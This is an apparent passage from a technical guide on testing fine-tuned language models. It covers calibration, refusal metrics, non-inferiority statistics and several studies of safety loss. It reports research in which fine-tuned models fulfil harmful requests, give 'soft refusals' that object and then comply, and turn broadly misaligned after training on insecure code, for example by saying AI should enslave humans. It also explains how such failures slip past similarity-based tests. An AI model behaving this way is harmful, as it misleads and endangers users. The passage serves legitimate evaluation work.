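The first two rows are for the small WinoGrande sets, where calibration-aware training did better than temperature scaling. But temperature scaling did better on a set of science questions, where Lin and colleagues got 0.046 with it and 0.092 with their own method. Laplace-LoRA, an earlier method that estimates the uncertainty after training, reached 0.078 on the small WinoGrande set. Wang and colleagues had only 80 examples for choosing the temperature, which may explain why temperature scaling helped them so little.

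In these experiments, Xiao and colleagues' "calibration-aware" method is ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and the letters of their correct answers. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore improve calibration, at least in a model that starts out badly overconfident. Accuracy also rose slightly. When they trained the Llama model to a higher accuracy, 83%, its ECE went back up to 0.090.

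The repair cut the Mistral model's ECE by two thirds, but GPT-4, acting as a judge, still slightly preferred the original model's answers, choosing them over the repaired model's 53% of the time.

Fine-tuning can also improve stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a training loss based on the Brier score, which rewards a model for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), the training target is the share of a model's own sampled answers that were correct.

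Developers without labelled answers can use the pretrained model to improve calibration. Tan and colleagues gave the pretrained model the instruction-tuned model's answers and used the probabilities it assigned to them as the confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.17 to 0.03 without changing any answers. On Natural Questions, it lowered ECE from 0.45 to only 0.25.

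Recalibration that works on familiar questions may not work as well on other subjects. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions and then tested it on computer science, engineering, law and health. Without recalibration, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 on new elementary science questions and 0.34 to 0.38 on the other subjects. Temperature scaling lowered these figures to 0.07 and 0.16 to 0.23. A pharmacy that calibrates its assistant on questions about opening hours still needs to check the assistant's confidence on questions about medicines.

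## Can a similarity score show whether a model is still safe?

The test questions for a similarity check usually come from the fine-tuning task. The test set for a pharmacy's assistant will cover opening hours and perhaps medicines, but it won't include a question about how to forge a prescription. If fine-tuning has made the assistant willing to answer that question, its similarity score won't change.

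A safe model also doesn't give dangerous or deceptive answers to people who didn't ask for them. Such answers can appear in response to ordinary questions, but if they are rare, they barely change the average score. Suppose 1,000 answers averaged 0.85 before fine-tuning, and ten of them now contain dangerous advice that lowers their scores from 0.85 to 0.55. The average falls by 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, to 0.847, which still rounds to 0.85.

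Assuming a fall of 0.30 also favors the metric, and a gain in score from style could mask many more such answers, just as it could mask factual errors. A direct test of safety also needs many questions to bound the rate of failures this rare.

### Reference refusals

One possible fix is to add harmful requests to the test set and give each one a refusal as its reference. This might work because, according to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), models that handle both images and text typically refuse in standard phrases they learned during training, though the phrases vary between models and languages.

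Suppose a caller asks the pharmacy's assistant how to forge a prescription, and the reference is "Sorry, but I cannot help you with that."

| Reply | Safe? | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging prescriptions is illegal. | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Sorry for the wait, but I can help you with that. | No | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| The reference sentence, then 40 words of instructions | No | 1.00 | 0.29 |

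The only safe reply, the reworded refusal, gets the lowest score. F1 penalizes the last reply for its length but still ranks it above the refusal.

In *sudoLLM* (2025), models were told to refuse unsafe requests with one fixed message, but they still produced many variations of it. A filter that looked for words like "sorry" also wrongly counted a reply as a refusal when the model said it was sorry to hear about a patient's discomfort and then gave advice. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) describes "soft refusals", in which a model first objects to a request and then goes along with it. Phrase matching miscounted these until the researchers changed it to check for an answer before checking for a refusal.

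A refusal may also contain no refusal phrase. The rating rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but leaves out the information the user asked for.

Embeddings can recognize more ways of saying no, but that doesn't help if the metric checks the wrong part of the reply. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a detector that compares the opening of a reply with a list of standard refusals. If any opening stretch has a cosine similarity above 0.6, the reply counts as a refusal, whatever comes after it. Ignoring the rest makes sense in this study, which applies the detector to harmless questions to find models that refuse too often. Applied to harmful questions, the detector would rate a model as safe even if it apologized and then complied.

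Tests of phrase matching against human judgment disagree about how much these problems matter. In *SCANS* (2024), three people judged replies from two older models, and their refusal rates came out close to those from a list of phrases. But the researchers had adjusted the models' internal activations, and they noticed that the adjusted models might refuse in more fixed phrases than usual. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test with 44 categories of unsafe request, found much weaker agreement. It uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

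κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Phrase matching scored 37.4% on this measure, where 0 is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Judge models trained on human verdicts about the same unsafe requests scored over 80%.

Comparing a model's refusals with reference refusals works especially poorly after fine-tuning for tone, because the tuning changes how the model words everything, including its refusals. As with factual answers, the score may rise or fall depending on the tone of the references, even if the model refuses just as often.

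### Comparing replies with the average safe answer

A developer could avoid relying on one wording by collecting many safe answers, averaging their embeddings, and measuring how close each new answer is to that average. Researchers have proposed this method for detecting models with hidden harmful behaviour. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested it with four embedding models on three collections of answers that people or language models had labelled safe or unsafe. For the two collections with human labels, he compared safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, so that differences in topic couldn't reveal which answers were safe.

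The table shows AUROC, which is here the probability that a random safe answer scores higher than a random unsafe one. Each range covers the four embedding models.

| Collection | Closeness to the average safe answer | Safe average minus unsafe average |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, human labels | 0.51–0.55 | 0.59–0.62 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, human labels | 0.46–0.50 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Aegis 2.0, labels from language models | 0.36–0.41 | 0.75–0.79 |

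Closeness to the safe average distinguished safe from unsafe answers about as well as guessing on the human-labelled collections, and worse than guessing on Aegis, where unsafe answers tended to score higher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, answer length did better, with an AUROC of 0.60.

The reason is geometric. If s is the average embedding of safe answers and u the average for unsafe ones, then safe answers outscore unsafe ones on average by

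gap = (s · s − u · s) / ‖s‖

This is negative whenever the unsafe average, u, extends further in the direction of s than s does. Safe and unsafe answers to the same request share a topic, so s and u point in nearly the same direction and small differences determine the sign. Because the sign depends on u, safe examples alone can't determine it, however many there are. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives a direction that separates the two groups, at least on average, and works better, as the last column shows.

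The similarity score still doesn't work well enough for a safety check. Using the embedding model MiniLM on PKU-SafeRLHF, Kadadekar set a pass mark that should let through 5% of unsafe answers. Only 17% of safe answers passed, compared with 6% when he used closeness to the safe average alone.

Unlike a set of reference refusals, these collections contain safe answers of which at most 5% open with a standard refusal phrase. Most of the others presumably handle the request harmlessly. Comparing replies with a refusal written for each prompt might separate good ones from bad ones more sharply, but safe answers that explain a risk or suggest somewhere to get help would then score low.

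### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

This matters because ordinary fine-tuning may make a model less safe, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were among the first to show in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, going through the data once. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often it gave a 5, the most harmful rating.

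| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models still performed well on harmless tasks, so a check of ordinary answers would not have revealed the loss of safety. The damage also varied by type of request. Requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a few harmful test prompts from a single category could miss it. When they mixed 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 20% to 22%, still about four times its level before fine-tuning.

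Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the exercise with newer models and asked how far a single result can be trusted. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on equal-sized parts of Alpaca and Dolly, after removing questions related to safety. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which control things like the order of the training examples, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. With some extra runs, this gave 150 models. Each model responded to the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model decided how many it had fulfilled.

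Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly substantially raised that share in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. A single model could also give opposite answers to the same request. When asked for insults aimed at Asian students, one Llama model scolded the user the first time and wrote xenophobic abuse the next.

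Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less harm, and one pass through the Dolly version improved safety slightly. They conclude that most of the damage comes from new content in the training data rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

There may be another explanation, because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but its footnotes link to the plain pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, the models had few trained refusals to lose. They would have learned to do what users ask, including harmful things, from Alpaca and Dolly, and much less of that from training on their own answers. This explanation doesn't apply to the results of Qi and colleagues, who started from chat models with safety training.

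Unlike the other models in the study, GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial one, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning, which was done through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, whose logs mention a safety evaluation. Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model themselves would not have such safeguards.

### Insecure code and bad advice

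All of these tests measure whether a model refuses. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe damage that they would mostly miss. The researchers first reported this damage in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time on new requests.

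It also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. Some said AI should enslave humans, while others praised Nazi ideology or recommended something illegal. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

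Yet the models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so adding harmful prompts and reference refusals to the test set would not have exposed them. A similarity score on held-out programming tasks would not have exposed them either, because those references would also contain insecure code, and the fine-tuned model would match them better than the original did.

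In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. So two models can learn to write the same code and score about equally well against the same references, even though only one of them gives malicious advice.

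The 20% applies to eight selected questions, so it doesn't estimate how often a customer would get such an answer. Betley and colleagues caution that these questions may not predict practical harm. Training on secure code had no comparable effect, so a developer with good data has less reason to worry. But faulty data can be hard to spot. Betley and colleagues cite another team that trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A pharmacy that fine-tunes on old chat logs may well be training on some bad medical advice.

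Reading the training data may not be enough to tell whether a model is still safe. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequences that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

How misaligned a model appears also depends on the form of the test. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for them in a code format, closer to its training data. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) found a similar gap between text and images. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small model that accepts both, on photographs of faces paired with racist stereotypes. A judge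 model then rated its answers to unrelated questions for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers to questions with images averaged 71, compared with 1 for the original model. Answers to text-only questions averaged 41.

With the smallest LoRA adapter, the score was about 1 on text alone but 39.12 with images, so a developer who tested only text would have missed the problem. The paper reports the same 39.12 for a larger adapter and a dataset with only 10% harmful examples, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Gulati and Raval also kept the worst of three answers to each question, which raises all of the scores by design. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered the score with images from 71 to 41, so fine-tuning can also repair some of this damage.

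### Why an unrelated task can affect safety

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that training a model on unrelated subjects, such as arithmetic or opening hours, can still affect its safety. Earlier research suggests that safe behaviour depends on a small number of directions in the space of a model's weights. A model has billions of weights, so an update for an unrelated task should almost always miss those few directions. Springer and colleagues argue that training may start out clear of them and still bend towards them.

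Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. After a short training time t,

change in weights ≈ −t g + (t² / 2) H g

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions entirely, but the second, which comes from the curvature of the loss, may enter them. If it does, the drift into those directions grows with t². The damage grows with the square of the drift, or t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. A sudden collapse after little early damage would then be unsurprising.

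Springer and colleagues define the damage as the change in the model's probabilities for answers to safety-related prompts. Those prompts may look nothing like the fine-tuning data, so a good score on the fine-tuning task doesn't show whether the damage occurred.

Springer and colleagues' claim that degradation is inevitable holds only under certain conditions. Their argument assumes that the base model behaves perfectly on safety-related prompts and that the pull from the curvature is strong enough, and it covers only the early part of training. They couldn't measure the pull in real models because the calculation takes too much compute.

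The paper's own experiments gave mixed results. A judge model rated the harmfulness of replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. After training on 100 school math problems, a small Qwen model rose from 1.24 to 3.63 with LoRA and to 3.42 with full fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning, but with LoRA it stayed at 1.10, as it did after training on conversation summaries. The paper nevertheless states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. It also proposes predicting which datasets are dangerous by measuring how far an update reaches into the sensitive directions. This mostly worked for full fine-tuning but not for LoRA, which many developers use.

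### When safety appears to improve

Other studies have found no loss of safety, or even a gain. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues raise the broadest challenge in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They object that earlier researchers often chose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real developer would pick the version that does best at the task. Their team includes three of the four researchers behind the 2025 study of random seeds.

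They fine-tuned four instruction-following models with LoRA on four tasks with checkable answers and kept the most accurate version of each. The models then answered 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, classified the replies. Here are five of the sixteen model-task combinations.

| Model and task | Accuracy on the task | Replies judged harmful |
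|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, yes-or-no reading questions | 42% → 87% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science problems with reasoning | 48% → 74% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 58% → 73% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, school mathematics | 44% → 77% | 6.8% → 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, multiple-choice science | 86% → 91% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

Accuracy rose in all sixteen combinations. The share of harmful replies rose in eleven and fell in five, though some of these changes were tiny. The gains in accuracy therefore did not show whether measured safety had improved or declined, even though Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy directly rather than through a similarity score.

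The jump in the last row probably reflects meaningless replies rather than harmful ones. The multiple-choice task had taught the model to answer with a single letter, and such models often gave equally short and meaningless replies to the unsafe prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined one Qwen3 4B model with this problem and found that Llama Guard had judged many of its one-letter replies unsafe. A model that answers "C" to a request for a forged prescription has lost the ability to hold a conversation, but it hasn't helped the user forge anything.

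The choice of test also affected whether models that still wrote proper sentences looked safer after fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of plainly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. As Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard classified fewer of its replies as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench judge, which checks for compliance instead of harm, counted more of them as fulfilling the request. Both results can be right, since a model can comply with a request and still produce something harmless.

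These results weaken the claim that harmless fine-tuning always makes models less safe. They don't support the opposite assumption either, because several models did become less safe, and nobody could have identified them from their task performance.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, or how improbable the replies are according to another language model, alongside any safety score. A similarity score against reference refusals would also reveal the one-letter replies, because it would drop to almost zero. But it would drop just as far if the model had only learned to refuse in different words, so a developer who sees such a drop should read some of the replies to find the cause.

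## What must a statistical test show before anyone can say nothing got worse?

Even when a developer measures the right thing, such as wrong dosages or broken refusals, the result depends partly on which questions happened to be in the evaluation. To certify that nothing got worse, the developer has to rule out a loss despite this chance variation, which the statistical test most people try first can't do.

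### Why "no significant difference" proves nothing

A small test can show no significant difference even when accuracy drops from 90% to 84%, as in the earlier example with 50 questions. The difference would still not be significant if fine-tuning changed five of the 50 answers, all from right to wrong. An exact test treats these changes like five coin tosses that all land the same way, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

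*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that finding no statistically significant difference is not evidence of equivalence. People who publish models often skip the equivalence test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, was as good as the original. None of the sources had said in advance how large a difference would still count as equal, and none had released the individual answers needed to check the claim. The claims may still be true. Ten of the 11 that Singh could assess probably rested on enough questions to support a margin of two points.

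### The non-inferiority test

Drug researchers have long had to deal with this problem. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that it isn't much worse. The standard account is the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US drug regulator. With the base model in place of the existing drug and the fine-tuned model in place of the new one, the two hypotheses are

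H₀: base accuracy − fine-tuned accuracy ≥ M

H₁: base accuracy − fine-tuned accuracy < M

M is the margin, the smallest loss that the developer would not accept. The test assumes a loss of at least M until the data rule it out. If both models answer the same n questions, and fine-tuning turns b right answers wrong and c wrong answers right, then

loss d = (b − c) / n

standard error = √{[(b + c)/n − d²] / n}

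upper bound = d + 1.645 × standard error

The model passes only if the upper bound is below M. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% level, at which a model whose true loss is exactly M has a 5% chance of passing. Drug regulators usually allow only 2.5%, which raises the factor to 1.96.

Here are two possible results for a test with 1,550 questions and a margin of two percentage points. In both, one model is right and the other is wrong on 10% of the questions.

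| Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Measured loss | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | Passes |
| 88 | 67 | 1.4 points | 2.7 points | Fails |

An ordinary two-sided test of the second result gives a p-value of about 0.1, so one could again have accurately reported "no significant difference" for a model that fails.

A model can also pass a non-inferiority test while being measurably worse. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that did part of its calculation at lower precision. Its accuracy over about 25,000 questions fell by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. But with a standard error of 0.19 points, the upper bound on the loss is 1.1 points, so the model would pass with a two-point margin. Their test checks for any loss, while a non-inferiority test checks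 whether the loss is smaller than the margin. If a developer publishes the interval along with the verdict, readers can see whether there is evidence of a loss and how large it could be.

### Choosing the margin

In its guidance, the FDA explains how it set the margin for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the established drug streptokinase had prevented an estimated 2.6 deaths per 100 patients, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. With a margin above 2.1, a drug that did nothing might have passed. The FDA wanted reteplase to keep at least half of that benefit, so the trial had to rule out 1.05 more deaths per 100 patients than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

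A developer can choose a margin in a similar way. If the base model is three points more accurate than the model it replaced, a three-point margin would let fine-tuning cancel the entire upgrade. The choice also depends on how much harm an error could do. A two-point margin permits almost 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. A pharmacy might accept that for questions about opening hours but not for questions about dosages.

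The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns researchers against choosing a margin merely because a trial of feasible size could meet it. If a trial can't be large enough for a sensible margin, they should admit that they can't show what they wanted to. The draft also strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after the trial.

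Some AI researchers now follow these rules. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a two-point margin, first set in a preregistered plan, and the stricter 2.5% level. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a three-point margin, which the researchers say they chose after seeing the data. Their verdicts were the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, but that range is narrow.

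### How many questions are enough?

The required number of questions depends on the margin M and on D, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × D / M²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for the one-sided 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, which means that a model with no true loss has an 80% chance of passing. If D is 10% and M is two points,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,546

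The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The example above | 1,546 |
| Margin of 1 point | 6,183 |
| Models differ on 20% of questions | 3,092 |
| One-sided 2.5% level | 1,963 |
| Fine-tuned model truly 1 point worse | about 6,200 |
| Fine-tuned model truly 1 point better | about 690 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A true loss of one point has the same effect when the margin is two points, because the test then has to distinguish a loss of one point from a loss of two.

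Singh gives this formula for an equivalence test, which also fails a model that is too much better than the original. The formula is right for a non-inferiority test, but it underestimates how many questions an equivalence test needs. With 1,546 questions, an equivalence test has only about 60% power, and reaching 80% takes 2,141.

Much of the efficiency comes from giving both models the same questions. If each model answered its own set and got about half of them right, each would need around 7,700 questions. Many developers lose this advantage when they calculate error bars. Evaluation software often reports a separate standard error for each model, and combining the two as if they were independent makes the error bar on the difference too wide. In a typical case described by Kübler and colleagues, the error bar is 2.2 times too wide, which is enough to make a real loss look like chance.

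The developer can't know D without running both models. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, the median D was 12%, but fine-tuning may change more or fewer answers than compression does. The developer could estimate D with a small pilot test, using questions that the final test doesn't reuse.

The formula also assumes the questions are independent. If ten questions come from the same medicine leaflet, a model that misreads the leaflet may get several of them wrong. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the non-inferiority test to such clusters. For planning, statisticians commonly multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the required number of questions rises from 1,546 to about 2,940.

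### Assay sensitivity

This arithmetic assumes that the score responds to damage. If a metric gave every answer 0.85, the measured loss would be zero, and every model would pass whatever the margin. Drug researchers say such a test lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of a given size if there is one. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) points out that two drugs can look alike either because both work or because neither does.

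In the MedMeta experiment, the models' conclusions contradicted the published ones, yet no model's average BERTScore fell by more than 0.01. If those averages held in a larger test, all seven models would pass with a margin of 0.02.

Careless measurement can help a drug pass a non-inferiority trial by hiding a loss. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is better, it tends to hide the benefit, so the company has a reason to be careful. Careless measurement can also hide a fine-tuned model's losses. If a grader randomly misjudges 10% of answers from both models, a true loss of two points shrinks to 1.6. Faulty answer-extraction software can hide even more. Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's output, and its measured accuracy on school mathematics went from 23% to 57%. Under the faulty rule, many correct answers already count as wrong, so the model can lose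 them without lowering its score.

Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. When they ran a base model ten times with some randomness, 5,604 of 12,032 questions had the same result every time. Leaving these out saves a lot of computing when testing small technical changes. It is riskier after fine-tuning, because the omitted questions include those the base model always answered correctly, and new errors on them would reveal lost knowledge.

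### Testing the test with damaged models

Some drug trials set out to show that a drug doesn't cause a certain side effect. The FDA's E 10 guidance says such a trial should ordinarily include a group given a treatment known to cause it. If that group shows no side effect either, the trial couldn't have detected one. A developer can do the same with copies of the model damaged by a known amount, about as large as the margin, and check that they fail the test.

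For factual errors, the developer can take the base model's answers to the 1,550 questions, pick 31 correct ones, and change a date or dosage in each. That is a loss of two points. A program that checks the dates and dosages will find all 31. ROUGE-1 would barely notice them. At 0.09 for each wrong year, as in the sentence about the pool, the average would fall by 0.0018, so the margin for ROUGE-1 could be no larger than that. If rewording makes individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, the test would need

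n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.15² / 0.0018² ≈ 43,000 questions

Even then, a gain of 0.002 from a closer match in style would cancel the loss.

A developer can easily inflate a model's confidence by lowering the temperature. On a question with two options, halving the temperature raises a probability from 80% to 94%. A similarity metric will never fail the model for this change. To check whether a calibration test will, the developer can lower the temperature until calibration error has risen by the largest acceptable amount, then run the test.

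The developer can weaken refusals by fine-tuning copies of the model on data with different shares of harmful examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used this approach to check a test for changes in a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. With its reasoning switched off, one model drifted steadily as the harmful share grew, by 30 percentage points when 75% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not make the models less aligned on the study's measure of self-interest, so the change on that measure came from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning in general. Developers also need a harmless control like this, such as a version with a new tone but the same facts. If that version fails, the test is reacting to style.

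The damage used to check a test also has to be realistic. Embedding detectors perfectly caught answers swapped in from other questions but struggled with models' own mistakes, so catching crude errors is weak evidence that a test will catch realistic ones. One option is to train a copy of the model on false facts until human graders find that its accuracy has dropped by the margin, then check the test on the errors the copy makes on its own.

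### Failures too rare to see

For some requests, the developer hopes to see no failures at all. If a model fails on each prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Prompts with no failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
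|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A single failure in 300 prompts would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Even a perfect result on 300 may not be reassuring, because the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If 2,000 callers a year ask the pharmacy's assistant for something dangerous, a 1% failure rate means 20 harmful answers.

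The rule holds only if the prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Three hundred rewordings of one question about forged prescriptions provide much less information than 300 different requests. The bound is also little help in estimating the risk from a caller who keeps rephrasing a request until the model complies, since that caller is looking for the rare prompts that work.

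### Several properties at once

A claim that quality is intact covers several properties, and the model has to pass a test for each. Requiring every test to succeed doesn't make a false certificate more likely, but it does make a good model more likely to fail. As FDA guidance on trials with multiple endpoints explains, two independent tests with 80% power each have a 64% chance of both succeeding. With five such tests, the chance that all succeed is 33%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 96% power for each test, which increases the number of questions per property from 1,546 to about 2,800. The FDA doesn't allow researchers to compensate by loosening the significance level.

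The opposite problem arises when a developer can test many versions and needs only one to pass. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each with a true loss equal to the margin, and releases any that passes. If each has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version first and then testing it on fresh questions.

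Combining the properties into one score would require fewer questions, but according to the FDA guidance, an overall result can look favorable even if the most important component got worse.

### Equal scores, different answers

Even a single property can change a good deal while its average stays the same, as when a model loses 80 correct answers and gains 80 others. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) reported that compressed models with accuracy close to the original's had many "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The compressed models also did significantly worse when writing free-form answers.

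Singh has since measured flips on a larger scale, across 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, 34 of an older model's answers to 198 multiple-choice questions went from right to wrong, and another 34 went from wrong to right.

A count of flips needs a baseline, because some occur even when the model is unchanged. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B or moved it to different hardware or software, tiny rounding differences flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its results. Flips also don't always mean harm. Two lower-precision versions of the model had flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues therefore criticize Dutta and colleagues for treating the flip rate itself as a sign of damage.

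*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) looks at smaller changes, in the model's choice of individual tokens. It measures how far compression shifts the model's probabilities and tries to predict from that how many choices will change. The relationship held in two preregistered tests, except on code for two new models.

The most useful check on a fine-tuned model is to look at which answers flipped between right and wrong. Suppose 300 of the 1,550 test questions concern medicines, and fine-tuning loses 30 correct answers there and gains 10. Accuracy on medicines has fallen by 6.7 points, but a net gain of 20 correct answers about opening hours would leave the overall average unchanged. Someone reading the list of lost answers would quickly see the problem. If accuracy on medicines matters separately, it needs its own margin and enough questions to test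 it.

### Detecting any change at all

Some tests skip the question of quality and ask whether two models produce the same distribution of outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for customers who want to know whether a company is really serving the model it advertises. The customer collects several outputs from each model for the same prompts. The test measures the similarity k of two outputs by counting the positions at which they have the same token, then calculates

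distance = average k within model A + average k within model B − 2 × average k between A and B

If two models are the same, their outputs should resemble each other as much as outputs from one model do, so the distance between the two sets of outputs should be near zero. With 25 prompts and about 10 outputs for each, the test detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median power of 77%. Gao and colleagues applied it in 2024 to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

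The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a model had made one pass through 1,000 programming examples, even though the test's prompts only asked for continuations of Wikipedia text. This is further evidence that narrow training affects unrelated outputs, but it doesn't show whether the Wikipedia text got worse. A model fine-tuned for a friendlier tone should fail a sensitive enough test of this kind, because its developer changed its outputs on purpose. Passing doesn't prove that two models are equal either, since a test with 77% power misses nearly a quarter of real changes.

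The result depends on what the test compares. Gao and colleagues point out that if k depends only on whether each answer is correct, the test covers differences in accuracy but not style. Even then, it doesn't set a limit on how much accuracy was lost, so it can't replace a non-inferiority test.

Newer methods, such as those in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), also test only whether a model has changed. After certifying a version, a developer can use them to check that the hosting company hasn't replaced it.

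*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding what changed. The method gives the original and altered models the same prompts, grouped by topic, and describes in words how their outputs differ in each group. It then tests statistically whether each description distinguishes the two models' outputs, correcting for the number of descriptions tested. A developer could use this to find damage that nobody had thought to test for, then choose a margin for it and measure it on new questions.

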